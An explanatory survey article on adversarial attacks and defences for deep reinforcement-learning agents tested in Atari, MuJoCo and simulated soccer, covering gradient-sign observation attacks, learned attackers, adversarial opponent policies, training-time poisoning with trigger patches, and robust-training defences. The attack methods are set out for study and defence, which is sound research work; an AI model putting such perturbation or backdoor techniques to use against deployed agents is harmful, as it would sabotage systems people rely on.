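# Atari, MuJoCo and simulated robot soccer as testbeds for reinforcement-learning security: what they can and cannot show

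## What are Atari, MuJoCo and simulated robot soccer, and how is a learned agent attacked in them?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns how to act by trial and error instead of from examples of the right move. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts itself to score higher later. Researchers have used the method to train programs that play Go and video games, control robots and drive cars. An adversary can make such programs fail, and security researchers study how to cause and prevent these failures. Most of their experiments run in a few simulated worlds: old Atari console games, robot bodies in a physics simulator named MuJoCo, and simulated robot soccer.

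### The learning problem

Such a task is usually described as a Markov decision process, written (S, A, T, R, γ). S is the set of states, each a complete description of the world at one moment, and A is the set of actions. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. R(s, a, s′) is the reward, the number the agent receives for that step. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

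Often the agent receives an observation, x, rather than the state itself. The observation may be incomplete. For example, a single screen of the tennis-like game Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is going. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a set of possible observations and a function O(x | s), the probability of observing x in state s. The observation is the most important part for security because an attacker can falsify it without changing the state.

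A policy, π(a | x), is the rule by which the agent turns an observation into an action, or into probabilities over actions. In deep reinforcement learning the rule is a neural network, and the numbers that training adjusts are its weights, θ. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the return of an episode is the discounted sum of its rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. Many algorithms do this using the Q-value, Q(s, a), which is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Experimenters usually report the undiscounted sum of rewards. The nominal return is what the agent collects without an attacker, and the attacked return is what it collects when a specified attacker interferes.

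### What the agent receives and what it controls

Atari experiments run in the Arcade Learning Environment, an emulator of the Atari 2600 console that agents can control through a programming interface. Its documentation, Farama Foundation's *Environments*, lists 18 joystick actions (eight directions, each with or without the fire button, plus fire alone and doing nothing), of which most games need only some. The agent can receive either the 210 by 160 pixel colour picture a human player would see or the 128 bytes of the console's memory. Researchers usually process the pictures first. In an early attack study, *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) converted the last four screens to greyscale, shrank each to 84 by 84 pixels and rescaled the brightness to run from 0 to 1. Stacking four screens captures motion, which a single screen can't show,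 and gives the network 28,224 input numbers, all of which an attacker might alter.

The Atari games have no randomness of their own, so an agent can score very well by replaying a memorised sequence of button presses and ignoring the screen, as the Farama Foundation documentation warns. To counter this, *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) introduced "sticky actions", where the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. It does so with 25% probability in the current version of each game and never in an older version that is still available, so two papers that name the same game may have used different tasks.

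MuJoCo, short for "Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact", is a physics engine, which computes how jointed bodies move when motors turn their joints and their feet strike the ground. DeepMind acquired it in 2021 and made it open source in 2022. Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo* describes eleven standard tasks built on it, and security papers often use five in which a body has to run, hop or walk. The agent receives a list of numbers instead of an image, mainly the positions and velocities of its own joints, and outputs a torque (a turning force) for each motor. The figures below come from Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* and its companion pages *Hopper*, *Walker2D*, *Ant* and *Humanoid*.

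| Task | Body | Numbers observed | Torques | What ends an episode before 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | flat, two legs and a torso | 17 | 6 | nothing |
| Hopper | flat, one leg | 11 | 3 | torso too low or tilted too far |
| Walker2d | flat, two legs | 17 | 6 | torso outside 0.8–2.0 m, or tilted more than 1 radian |
| Ant | four legs, three dimensions | 105 | 8 | torso outside 0.2–1.0 m |
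| Humanoid | human shape, three dimensions | 348 | 17 | torso outside 1.0–2.0 m |

The reward is mostly forward speed, minus a small penalty for large torques. The four bodies that can fall also receive a fixed bonus for every step they stay up. The only randomness is a little noise in the initial pose and velocities.

The size of the observation depends on the software version. Ant's observation has 105 numbers in version 5 but only 27 in the documentation for version 4, which leaves out 78 contact-force readings. An attacker who may change every input by a small amount can therefore change far more inputs in version 5, even though the robot is the same.

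In simulated soccer, two or more agents share a world and observe each other. The version closest to the MuJoCo tasks above is Kick and Defend, a penalty shootout between two MuJoCo humanoids. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) gives its rules. The kicker wins if the ball passes between the posts. Otherwise the goalkeeper wins, provided it has stayed within three units of the goal. Each player controls its own motors and observes the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints, as well as the positions of its opponent's joints.

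Google Research Football (Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues, 2019) is much further from robotics. It uses a video-game engine to simulate full eleven-a-side matches, each lasting 3,000 frames. The agent chooses among 19 commands such as "short pass", "sprint" and "sliding", and the engine computes the limb movements. The agent can observe the rendered picture, a coarse map of where the players and ball are, or a summary of 115 numbers. By default it controls one player at a time, while simple scripted rules move the team-mates. The opposing team can be a scripted bot of adjustable strength or another trained policy. The agent receives +1 for scoring a goal and −1 for conceding one, with an optional extra reward for carrying the ball towards the opponent's end.

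RoboCup, an international robot football competition, also runs simulation leagues. In its 2D league, each team has eleven simulated robots and a coach agent. The 3D league simulates robot bodies in detail, and the RoboCup (2026) rules for the latest competition replace the league's old simulator with one based on MuJoCo, in which teams choose between two robot types, the T1 and the K1. According to Robohub's interview with two of the league's developers, *Tackling the 3D Simulation League*, the server sends each player a list of detected objects with some noise added, instead of camera images, so teams can concentrate on movement and decisions. Because these players have no vision network, they can't be used to study attacks on one.

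### Where an attacker can act

*Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ilahi, Usama and colleagues, 2020) sorts attacks by whether they target the state, action, model or reward. For experiments in these simulators, it is more useful to sort them by where the attacker intervenes in the loop between agent and environment, which can happen at five points.

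An observation attack changes the agent's observations before they reach the policy. Atari suits this attack well because each picture has thousands of inputs and a change can be too faint for a person to notice. In the MuJoCo tasks, the attack models falsified joint sensors. Researchers have formalised observation attacks as the state-adversarial Markov decision process. Gleave and colleagues question whether anyone could carry out such an attack in practice, since a pedestrian can step in front of a self-driving car but cannot add noise to chosen pixels of its camera image or make a building disappear.

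An attacker can also change the policy's actions before they reach the motors. MuJoCo suits this attack because torques are continuous, so an attacker can alter them slightly. In Atari, an attacker can only leave a joystick press as it is or replace it with another.

A third way to attack an agent is to change the physics of its world, by pushing the robot or by altering the friction under its feet or the mass of its limbs. Such attacks are easy to test in MuJoCo because a researcher can load an edited body model, whereas an Atari game offers only the modes and difficulty levels that its makers put in. Schott and colleagues point out that a falsified observation has no effect unless it changes the policy's decision at that step, while altered physics changes the next state whatever the policy decides.

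In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the rewards, the observations or the simulator during training, so that the agent learns the wrong behaviour. All three testbeds allow this, because in each of them the reward is a number that one piece of software passes to another. One aim of poisoning is to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal is present. In Atari, the signal can be a small patch in a corner of the screen.

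Finally, the attacker may control nothing except another player's body, which requires a world with two players and is the reason that soccer belongs among the testbeds. Gleave and colleagues describe the situation as a game in which the next state depends on both actions, T(s, a_α, a_ν), where α marks the adversary and ν the victim. They hold the victim's policy fixed. Its action is then only a random quantity that depends on the state, and one can fold it into the transition rule:

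T_α(s, a_α) = T(s, a_α, a_ν), with a_ν drawn from π_ν(· | s)

When the victim's policy is held fixed, the game becomes a Markov decision process with one player, the attacker, and the victim is part of the environment. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then search for a policy that beats this particular victim. In Kick and Defend, this search found goalkeepers that win without ever standing up.

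### The fast gradient sign method

The simplest way to compute an observation attack is the fast gradient sign method, which Huang and colleagues borrowed from work on image classifiers. As an invented example, a controller reads two sensors, x and y, and computes the score 3x − y. It pushes right if the score is positive and left if it is negative. At x = 0.02 and y = 0.04, the score is 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.02, so the controller pushes right.

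Suppose an attacker may change each reading by at most ε = 0.01. To lower the score, the attacker moves x down, because its weight is +3, and y up, because its weight is −1. The controller now receives x = 0.01 and y = 0.05, computes 0.03 − 0.05 = −0.02, and pushes left. The score falls by ε times the sum of the sizes of the weights, 0.01 × (3 + 1) = 0.04. Only the sign of each weight determines which way to move its reading, which is how the method got its name. Random noise of the same size is much less effective, because only one of the four ways to move both readings by 0.01 makes the score negative.

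A neural network is not a weighted sum, but close to any given input it behaves roughly like one, and the gradient plays the part of the weights. Let J(θ, x, y) be a loss, where x now stands for the whole observation and y for the network's own output. The loss is low when the network puts its weight on the action it currently prefers. The attacker computes how J changes with each input and takes one step uphill:

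x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

The method assumes that the agent's preferred action is a good one, which is reasonable if the agent is well trained. It needs an adjustment for DQN, one of the algorithms that Huang and colleagues attacked. DQN estimates a Q-value for every action and takes the action with the highest, so a tiny change in the input usually doesn't change the chosen action, and the gradient is zero. To compute the attack, they converted the Q-values into smooth probabilities, without changing the agent.

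The method works largely because the network has so many inputs. Each input contributes ε times the size of its weight, and the contributions all push the score in the same direction, whereas random errors largely cancel. With 28,224 inputs and ε = 0.001, the score moves by about 28 times the average weight size. On the four Atari games that Huang and colleagues tried, a perturbation budget of 0.001 often cut the return by half or more. An ordinary 8-bit image has brightness steps of about 0.004, so saving the altered picture in that format restores the original. The result therefore reveals a striking weakness in neural networks, but it is weaker evidence about attacks on cameras, since an attacker could hardly make such a small change with paint. Huang and colleagues also tried a budget that allows large changes to a few pixels. In Pong, the most effective change of this kind was to draw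 a false ball below the real one.

Computing the gradient in the formula requires the network's weights. An attacker who has the weights has white-box access, and an attacker without them has black-box access. Black-box access covers very different situations. One of Huang and colleagues' black-box attackers knows the game, the training algorithm and the shape of the network. It trains its own policy, uses that policy to compute the perturbation, and applies the perturbation to the target. This works less well than the white-box attack but still lowers the return significantly in most games. The black-box attacker in Gleave and colleagues has no copy of the victim but can play against the real one any number of times.

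### One wrong action in a sequence

An agent's action helps determine the next state, so a mistake can outlast the attack that caused it, whereas an image classifier's mistake on one photograph doesn't affect the next. If an attacker attacks once, in state s, and replaces the good action a with a worse one a′, the expected loss is the difference between their Q-values, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′). In Pong, this loss is close to zero while the ball is moving away from the agent's paddle and about one point when the ball is about to pass it.

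The same attack can look devastating on one task and mild on another, because some tasks end the episode when the robot falls. In Walker2d, an upright robot receives a reward of 1 per step plus its speed in metres per second. A robot walking at 3 metres per second would receive 4 per step, or about 4,000 over a full episode of 1,000 steps. If one bad torque at step 100 brings its torso below 0.8 metres, the episode ends with a return of about 400. HalfCheetah has no such rule, so the same stumble reduces the return only by the distance lost before the robot is running again.

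The loop can also help the agent recover. Suppose x in the two-sensor example is a pole's lean to the right, which a push to the right corrects. After the wrong push the pole leans further, say to x = 0.04 with y unchanged, and the true score rises to 0.08. The attacker can still lower the score by only 0.04, so the controller now pushes right. Counting wrong actions would miss both the fall and the recovery, so attack studies report the attacked return.

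The most common defence is adversarial training, in which the agent trains while an attacker interferes. Schott and colleagues write the goal as min over π of max over δ of J(π, δ), which means choosing the policy π with the lowest expected cost J under the worst disturbance δ that the rules allow. Domain randomisation is a milder method that uses no attacker. The simulator varies friction, masses and sensor noise at random during training, so the policy has to cope with the whole range. Engineers use it mainly to reduce the reality gap, the difference between how a policy behaves in simulation and on the physical system. Smaller gaps exist between versions of the same simulator. Until version 5, Walker2d had a friction value of 1.9 on its left foot and 0.9 on its right, according to its Farama Foundation page, so every policy trained on those versions learned to walk with unequal friction.

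## Why do security researchers test on games and simulated robots?

Researchers began to attack deep reinforcement learning agents in early 2017, starting with Atari. DQN had recently learned to play Atari games from the screen image, and researchers already knew how to fool image classifiers with tiny changes to their input. Because an Atari agent is also a neural network that takes images as input, attacks on classifiers needed little adaptation. Four papers appeared between January and May of that year.

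### The first attacks

Huang and colleagues ran the broadest of the four experiments, with four games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) and three training algorithms: DQN, plus TRPO and A3C, which adjust the policy's action probabilities directly. For every pair of game and algorithm, they trained five policies from different random starting weights, 60 in all, and each took up to two days on rented computers. They attacked only policies that reached at least 80% of the best score, and at most three per pair. Only one Seaquest policy trained with A3C qualified. Selecting policies this way matters because the fast gradient sign method assumes a well-trained agent, and because a policy that plays badly has little return to lose. Each reported score is an average over ten episodes.

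The researchers also compared ways of distributing the same perturbation budget. An attacker can change every input by up to ε, or concentrate the same total change, ε times the number of inputs, on the few inputs that matter most. With 28,224 inputs and ε = 0.001, the total is about 28, enough to turn 28 pixels from black to white. The concentrated attack lowered the return most, although a person might notice it. DQN policies were more vulnerable than the others, especially when the attacker spread the change over every pixel.

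Huang and colleagues tested their black-box attack on every pairing of the policies they had kept. It was weaker than the white-box attack when the attacker's policy and the target were trained separately with the same algorithm, and weaker still when they were trained with different algorithms. Even then it worked in most games, and the concentrated version lost almost none of its effect. The weakness therefore extends beyond a single network, and policies trained separately on the same game seem to depend on some of the same pixels.

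A month earlier, *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017) had described an attack on a DQN agent that was still learning Pong. The game was a rewrite in the Python library PyGame, not the Atari original. More than 70% of the perturbations computed on one network also affected a second network trained on the same recorded play, and the attacked agent kept losing for the rest of the experiment. Even without an attack, the agent won only 51% of its games against a simple scripted opponent after about 16 hours of training.

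The other two papers are about when an attacker should strike. In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Kos and Song (2017) found that perturbing every tenth frame of Pong had little effect. Perturbing only the frames where the agent's estimate of its future reward was high did far more damage with about as many perturbations, roughly 120 per episode. They also compared computed perturbations with random noise, which an attack study needs to do. Random noise hardly affected the agent at up to 0.02 per pixel and severely degraded its play at 0.05 or above, while computed perturbations succeeded at much lower levels. The agent's failures therefore came from the direction of the change as well as its size.

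In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) tested two attacks on five games. In the first, they attacked only when the policy strongly preferred one action over another. Attacking 25% of the steps did as much damage on average as attacking all of them. In the second, they tried to steer the agent into a chosen situation. They trained a model to predict future screens, searched for a series of button presses that would lead to the target screen, and perturbed each observation so that the agent pressed those buttons. In three of the five games, this attack reached targets up to 40 steps ahead more than 70% of the time.

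### What a simulator offers

A crash in a simulator hurts no one. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey of more than 500 papers, that systematic tests in which a robot might injure people are neither ethical nor legal. Simulation is also fast. Huang and colleagues trained each TRPO and A3C policy for 200 million steps. Even at one frame per step, that much play would take 38 days at the console's normal 60 frames per second. Training took two days or less. However, simulators are weakest on the rare, catastrophic failures that most need to be studied safely. Li and colleagues point out that these failures are especially hard to simulate because they often arise from the interaction of perception, control and contact with people.

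Games and simulators also let researchers repeat a test exactly. Lin and colleagues saved a snapshot of the game, played random actions from it to create a target screen, then restored the snapshot and launched the attack from the identical position. A researcher can likewise run an agent twice from one moment, with and without interference, and attribute the difference to the attack. This is much harder to do with pushes on a physical robot. Training can't be repeated as exactly. Behzadan and Munir note that similar networks trained on the same observations still end up with different weights, because training involves random choices. Two groups that follow the same training procedure will therefore attack somewhat different agents.

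Every task comes with a score, so researchers don't have to invent a measure of damage. Behzadan and Munir surveyed the young field in *The Faults in Our π∗s* (2018) and found that all studies used the mean return to judge an attack's success. But they called the field's metrics generally ad hoc and complained that the lack of consistent ones made results hard to compare. The return also doesn't show how an agent fails. A walking robot, for example, can lose the same number of points by falling over as by standing still. Lin and colleagues could not use the return for their attack, which steers an agent toward a target screen, so they measured the distance between the final screen and the target instead.

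A shared testbed could also save researchers from training agents, since they can attack ones that others have published. The first four papers benefited little from this, because each group trained its own agents. Sharing code mattered more. According to Behzadan and Munir's survey, the most popular source of attacks by 2018 was Cleverhans, a public library written for classifiers. The two had built a tool that connected it to public reinforcement learning code. *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, a 2026 paper on perturbation budgets, still relies on the official code of three earlier defences, but it trains every agent from scratch, four times per algorithm. That is better practice than downloading one agent, which might be unusually strong or weak.

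The experimenter can also give the attacker any power. In software, reading a policy's weights or rewriting each pixel before the agent sees it takes a few lines of code. This lets researchers study the worst case first and then take powers away, as Huang and colleagues did. But an attack can work in a simulator even if no real attacker could carry it out. The attacker in Behzadan and Munir's 2017 experiment has to change each screen after the game produces it and before the agent receives it. They did this by modifying the game, and suggest that a real attacker might do it by acting faster than the agent samples its surroundings or by delaying the signal.

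### How concentrated the field still is

Almost any simulator has these advantages, yet researchers use very few. A table in the survey by Li and colleagues lists defences for robot control and the environments in which each was tested. The totals below come from counting its rows.

| Environment listed | Defences, out of 46 |
|---|---|
| MuJoCo | 28 |
| Atari | 9 |
| MuJoCo, Atari or both | 29 |
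| MuJoCo, Atari or both, and nothing else | 22 |
| A physical robot or "real world" | 3 |

The count uses the labels as printed and treats each row as one defence, even where a row names two related methods. The totals may be slightly low, because two further rows are labelled only "Gym" or "Highway, Gym", and Gym is a software interface to Atari and MuJoCo tasks as well as others. The shares also depend on which papers the survey includes.

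Six of the 17 defences that list neither MuJoCo nor Atari protect vision-language-action models, a newer kind of robot controller that takes camera images and written instructions. Excluding those six raises the share of defences that use MuJoCo or Atari to almost three-quarters of the remaining 40. By contrast, only nine of the 30 attacks in the survey's matching table list MuJoCo or Atari, while ten list LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, or an extension of it. Many recent attackers have moved on to the newer controllers, but most of the listed defences protect small policies on the old tasks.

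### Comparability and habit

Researchers use simulations for safety, speed and repeatability, but they choose Hopper so often largely because earlier papers used it. *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* tests on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, with four established kinds of attacker. Its three defences are SA and WocaR, which penalise a policy for being sensitive to small changes in its observation, and ATLA, which trains the policy together with an attacker. Two 2026 papers, *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* and *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use versions of SA and WocaR as baselines, and the first also uses two versions of ATLA.

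Researchers have good reason to reuse the same tasks, because doing so makes defences easier to compare. If one defence keeps a return of 3,000 on Hopper under a budget of 0.075, and another keeps 3,000 on Walker2d under a budget of 0.05, nobody can say which is better, because the tasks, budgets and possible returns all differ. If both face the same attackers on Hopper with the same budget, a difference in their returns is at least evidence about the defences. A researcher who picks a new task also has to retrain every earlier defence on it, and readers may suspect that the task was chosen because it favours the new method.

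Results on the same task are not always comparable, though. *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* reports discounted returns with γ = 0.99, so a reward at step 500 counts for less than 1% of its value. If a robot falls at step 500 of a 1,000-step episode, its discounted return barely drops, even though its undiscounted return falls by roughly half. The paper also turns off a reward-scaling step in the official code because its method needs reliable estimates of how good each action is. Both choices are legitimate, but readers can't directly compare its numbers with undiscounted returns from other papers.

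The argument against testing on the same few tasks out of habit is that methods slowly become fitted to them, even if nobody cheats. In both 2026 defence papers, the researchers chose settings such as learning rates and penalty weights by trying several values for every method, old and new. This is fair to the older defences, but it also adapts every method to the tasks used. Publication adds to the effect, because researchers will probably revise or abandon a defence that fails on Hopper, even if it would have worked well on a robot arm. After several years, the surviving methods share the features that suit Hopper.

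In *Can we hop in general?*, Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) compared algorithms on different variants of Hopper and found that the choice of benchmark suite could drastically change which algorithms looked good. The variants did not seem to represent even one another, let alone legged robots in general. They studied ordinary learning performance, not attacks, but a security result on Hopper uses the same task and often the same algorithms. They also observed that researchers seldom justify their choice of benchmark and have no agreed vocabulary for doing so.

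Researchers can keep the same settings out of habit even when they change the task. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a library meant to unify such experiments, adds PointMaze, where an agent navigates a maze, and FetchReach, where a robot arm reaches for a point. For one of its defences, a combination of ATLA and SA, the observation budget is 0.15 on HalfCheetah, 0.05 on Walker2d and 0.075 on Hopper. PointMaze and FetchReach use all nine of Hopper's task-specific settings, including the 0.075 budget. A budget should reflect how far an attacker could falsify the sensors in question, which can't be inferred for a robot arm from a hopping leg. Reusing the number is not absurd, though, because the budgets apply to rescaled sensor readings.

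### What a successful or failed attack proves

One successful attack is enough to show that an agent has a weakness, but showing that it has none requires ruling out every permitted attack. Suppose an attacker may change each input in the agent's observations by at most ε. The agent has a weakness if at least one permitted set of changes over an episode lowers its expected return by an unacceptable amount. There are far too many sets to try them all. Even if the attacker may only raise or lower each of 28,224 inputs by exactly ε, a single observation allows 2 to the power of 28,224 patterns, a number with about 8,500 digits.

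The return an agent earns under attack is, apart from sampling error, only an upper limit on its worst-case return. If the best known attack leaves an agent with 3,000 points, a better attack might leave it with 300, but the worst case cannot be above 3,000. *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* runs four kinds of attacker and reports the largest loss that any of them causes. This lowers the limit, but only a certified bound, a mathematical proof that covers every permitted change, can guarantee a minimum return.

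An attack can easily fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's strength. Huang and colleagues converted DQN's Q-values into smooth probabilities before applying the fast gradient sign method, and DQN proved the most vulnerable of the three algorithms. Without that conversion, the attack would have left DQN's return almost unchanged, and they might have called DQN the most robust. The steering attack of Lin and colleagues worked less well on Seaquest and Chopper Command, which they attributed to their prediction model's inability to predict enemies that appear at random. Kos and Song retrained their Pong agent on perturbed screens until it withstood the fast gradient sign method, but warned that slower, more thorough attacks might still defeat it.

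Claims that one algorithm is more robust than another have the same problem, since they partly depend on attacks that failed. Lin and colleagues found DQN more vulnerable than A3C in most of their games but not in Pong, where Huang and colleagues did find it more vulnerable. The two groups used different attacks and trained their own agents, and either difference could explain the disagreement. Because A3C generally plays Atari better than DQN, Lin and colleagues also suggest that stronger players may be more robust. They compared only two algorithms on five games, so this is still a guess, though one worth testing.

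A successful attack in simulation proves that the policy has a real weakness, because only the game or the robot body is simulated. The policy is an actual neural network, and if a tiny change to its input reverses its decision, it would make the same mistake wherever it received the same numbers. The simulator determines whether that mistake loses a point, makes the robot fall or has no effect. Researchers need other evidence to establish how much harm the attack would do outside the simulator and whether anyone could deliver the altered numbers to a working machine.

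## What does the standard test assume about the agent and the attacker?

In most observation attacks on simulated robots, the attacker can falsify every sensor reading at every step, but only by a small amount. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the usual mathematical form of this threat model, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. The defences that researchers compare most often on MuJoCo use the same threat model, which limits what we can conclude from their scores.

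### The state-adversarial model

The model adds an attacker, h, to an ordinary Markov decision process. Each step has four parts:

1. The world is in state s.
2. The attacker shows the agent a false state, h(s), taken from a permitted set B(s).
3. The agent chooses action a with probability π(a | h(s)).
4. The world moves on from the true state s, with probability T(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives the true reward R(s, a, s′).

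The permitted set is usually a box around the true state. The attacker may change every input at once, each by at most ε, the perturbation budget. The attacker's rule depends only on the current state and stays the same throughout the test.

Researchers also use the phrase "robust reinforcement learning" for a different problem, in which the physics changes but the agent still observes the true state. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) warns against confusing the two. A policy that copes with a slippery floor may still fail when an attacker falsifies its joint-angle readings.

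In a small example from Zhang and colleagues, an attacker reduces the value of the best policy from 100 to 0. The agent is in one of three rooms and can either stay or move to the next. It earns 1 point for leaving room 1 and 1 point for each step it stays in room 2 or 3. With γ = 0.99 and no attacker, the best policy is to leave room 1 and then stay put, which is worth 100 from any room. The attacker can show the agent any room in place of the real one. In room 1 it shows room 2, so the agent stays, and in rooms 2 and 3 it shows room 1, so the agent leaves. The agent earns nothing in either case.

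An agent that tosses a coin at every step ignores its observations, so the attacker can't affect it, and its value is 50 from any room. An agent that always stays has a value of 0 from room 1 and 100 from rooms 2 and 3. Neither is better from every room, and Zhang and colleagues prove that no policy is best from all of them. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a policy that is best from every state, but under attack the most robust policy can depend on where the episodes start.

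### Why finding the best attack is a learning problem

Once the agent's policy is frozen, the attacker can treat it as part of the world. The attacker picks a false state ŝ, the agent reacts to it, and the world moves to s′ with probability

T_h(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) · T(s′ | s, a)

If the attacker's reward is the negative of the agent's, the attacker's problem is an ordinary Markov decision process in which its actions are the false observations it gives the agent. Zhang and colleagues prove that the best policy in this process is the best attack on the agent. Gleave and colleagues had similarly treated the victim as part of the environment in Kick and Defend, but their attacker moves a body instead of falsifying observations.

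It follows that a best attack exists under the usual conditions, and that it needs neither randomness nor memory. The agent's value under that attack satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

With three rooms, a computer can solve this equation by trying every false state. Hopper has 11 continuous readings, so an attacker has to learn an approximate solution, and nobody knows how close that solution comes to the true minimum.

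### Robust Sarsa, SA-RL and PA-AD

The simplest attacks try to change the agent's behaviour as much as possible. Zhang and colleagues' maximal action difference attack, for example, searches the box of allowed false observations for the one that changes the torques most. But a large change may not be harmful, since a hopping robot that pushes harder than planned may only jump further. To do more damage, the attacker needs to estimate how much each action would reduce the agent's reward.

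Zhang and colleagues' Robust Sarsa attack learns such an estimate:

1. Run the frozen policy without interference and record each state, action and reward, together with the next state and action. These five items give the older Sarsa algorithm its name.
2. Train a network Q(s, a) so that it approximately equals r + γQ(s′, a′), the reward now plus the discounted value of what follows.
3. During this training, penalise the network if its estimate changes sharply when the action changes slightly.
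4. In the test, adjust the false observation ŝ by repeated gradient steps so that Q(s, π(ŝ)) falls, and bring ŝ back inside the box whenever it leaves.

The training loss combines the error from step 2 with the penalty from step 3:

[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]² + λ · max over â near a of [Q(s, â) − Q(s, a)]²

The penalty is there because a network's estimate may drop steeply for a small change of action that is actually harmless, and the gradient would then lead the attacker to that action. On Hopper, the attack left a policy trained with the common algorithm PPO with a return of 2,757 without the penalty and 779 with it. On Humanoid, however, the attack was stronger without the penalty.

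Robust Sarsa also can't plan an attack over several steps, such as doing less damage now to make the agent fall later. It learns Q from episodes without an attack, so it picks the action that would be worst for the agent if the attack stopped after that step.

SA-RL, the attacker from *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, can plan ahead because it is trained by reinforcement learning. A second network receives the true state, outputs a change within the box, and is trained on the agent's reward with the sign reversed. It learns by trial and error, so it doesn't need the agent's weights. The attack is difficult because the network must set many numbers at each step: 17 on HalfCheetah, 376 on the version of Humanoid that Zhang and colleagues used, and 28,224 on a stack of four Atari screens.

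*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) introduced PA-AD, which reduces this number by splitting the attack into two parts. A learned "director" chooses which way to push the agent's action, and an "actor" computes the false observation that pushes it that way. On HalfCheetah, the director only has to choose a direction in the space of 6 torques. The actor follows the gradient of the agent's policy, so PA-AD needs the policy's weights.

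### SA regularisation, RADIAL and WocaR-RL

The three defences that researchers compare most often add a penalty to the ordinary training loss instead of training against any of these attackers. The total loss is L_RL + λL_robust, where the weight λ sets how much nominal return to give up for robustness. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* gives the formulas below for PPO, shown here with simpler symbols.

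SA regularisation, from Zhang and colleagues, penalises the policy when a permitted false observation can change its behaviour:

L_SA = average over s of max over ŝ in B(s) of D(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ))

D is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of action probabilities. It is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if no action has a nonzero probability in both. On MuJoCo tasks, the penalty amounts to the squared change in the mean torques, divided by their variance. On Atari, the penalty applies when some permitted picture could raise another action's Q-value very near or above that of the agent's preferred action.

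The maximum over ŝ is the hard part to compute. A gradient search can't start from the true state, because the change there is zero and so is the gradient. Zhang and colleagues add random noise so the search can start, but it may still miss the worst observation. Their alternative, convex relaxation, passes the whole box through the network layer by layer and computes a range that is wider than necessary but certain to contain every possible output. RADIAL and WocaR-RL use the same technique.

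SA regularisation treats all changes of behaviour alike, including harmless ones. RADIAL, which Oikarinen and colleagues proposed in 2021, takes account of whether an action is good. PPO scores each recorded action by its advantage A, the amount by which it beats the policy's average in that state, and makes actions with a positive advantage more probable. RADIAL computes the same loss with pessimistic probabilities. A good action counts with the lowest probability that a permitted false observation could give it, and a bad action with the highest:

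L_RADIAL = −average of min(ρA, clip(ρ)A), with ρ = π_wc(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

Here π_wc contains the pessimistic probabilities, π_old is the policy before the update, and "clip" keeps the ratio close to 1 so one update can't change the policy too much. Suppose a good action has probability 0.6, which an attacker could reduce to 0.3. RADIAL uses 0.3 where ordinary PPO would use 0.6, so training also has to raise the lower probability.

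WocaR-RL, which Liang and colleagues proposed in 2022, looks further ahead. It trains an extra network, Q_wc(s, a), to estimate the return if the agent takes action a now and the attacker does its worst from the next step on:

Q_wc(s, a) = average of r + γ · min over a′ in A_adv(s′) of Q_wc(s′, a′)

A_adv(s′) contains every action that a permitted false observation could cause in state s′. The loss has the same form as RADIAL's, but uses the ordinary probability ratio and replaces A with Q_wc. It therefore favours actions that lead to states where an attacker can do little harm. A robot might, for example, learn to keep its torso well above the height at which the episode ends. WocaR-RL estimates Q_wc from ordinary episodes, so training needs no attacker.

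### The three defences as bounds on one gap

*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* connects the three losses to a single quantity, the gap G between the nominal return and the return under the best attack, both discounted. Let D̄ be the average total variation distance between the agent's behaviour with and without that attack, over the states the agent visits when nobody interferes. The paper proves three upper bounds:

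| Defence | Bound on the gap G |
|---|---|
| SA regularisation | αD̄ |
| RADIAL | −E[A(s, a)] / (1 − γ) + α_A D̄, with actions chosen under attack |
| WocaR-RL | −E[A_wc(s, a)] / (1 − γ) + 2αD̄, with actions chosen without attack |

E is an average, A_wc is the advantage calculated from Q_wc, and α and α_A are constants. The SA penalty D̄ appears in every bound. According to the paper, this is why adding SA regularisation to RADIAL or WocaR-RL makes agents more robust, an effect experimenters had noticed but not explained.

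The explanation works well for RADIAL. The advantage term measures how much the attacked actions would reduce the agent's return if it stayed in the states it normally visits, and D̄ accounts for the attack also leading it into other states. The explanation is weaker for WocaR-RL. The paper's proofs elsewhere use an identity that makes −E[A_wc] / (1 − γ) equal to −G, so the bound becomes G ≤ −G + 2αD̄. This is the SA bound rearranged, and it doesn't explain what WocaR-RL's own loss contributes.

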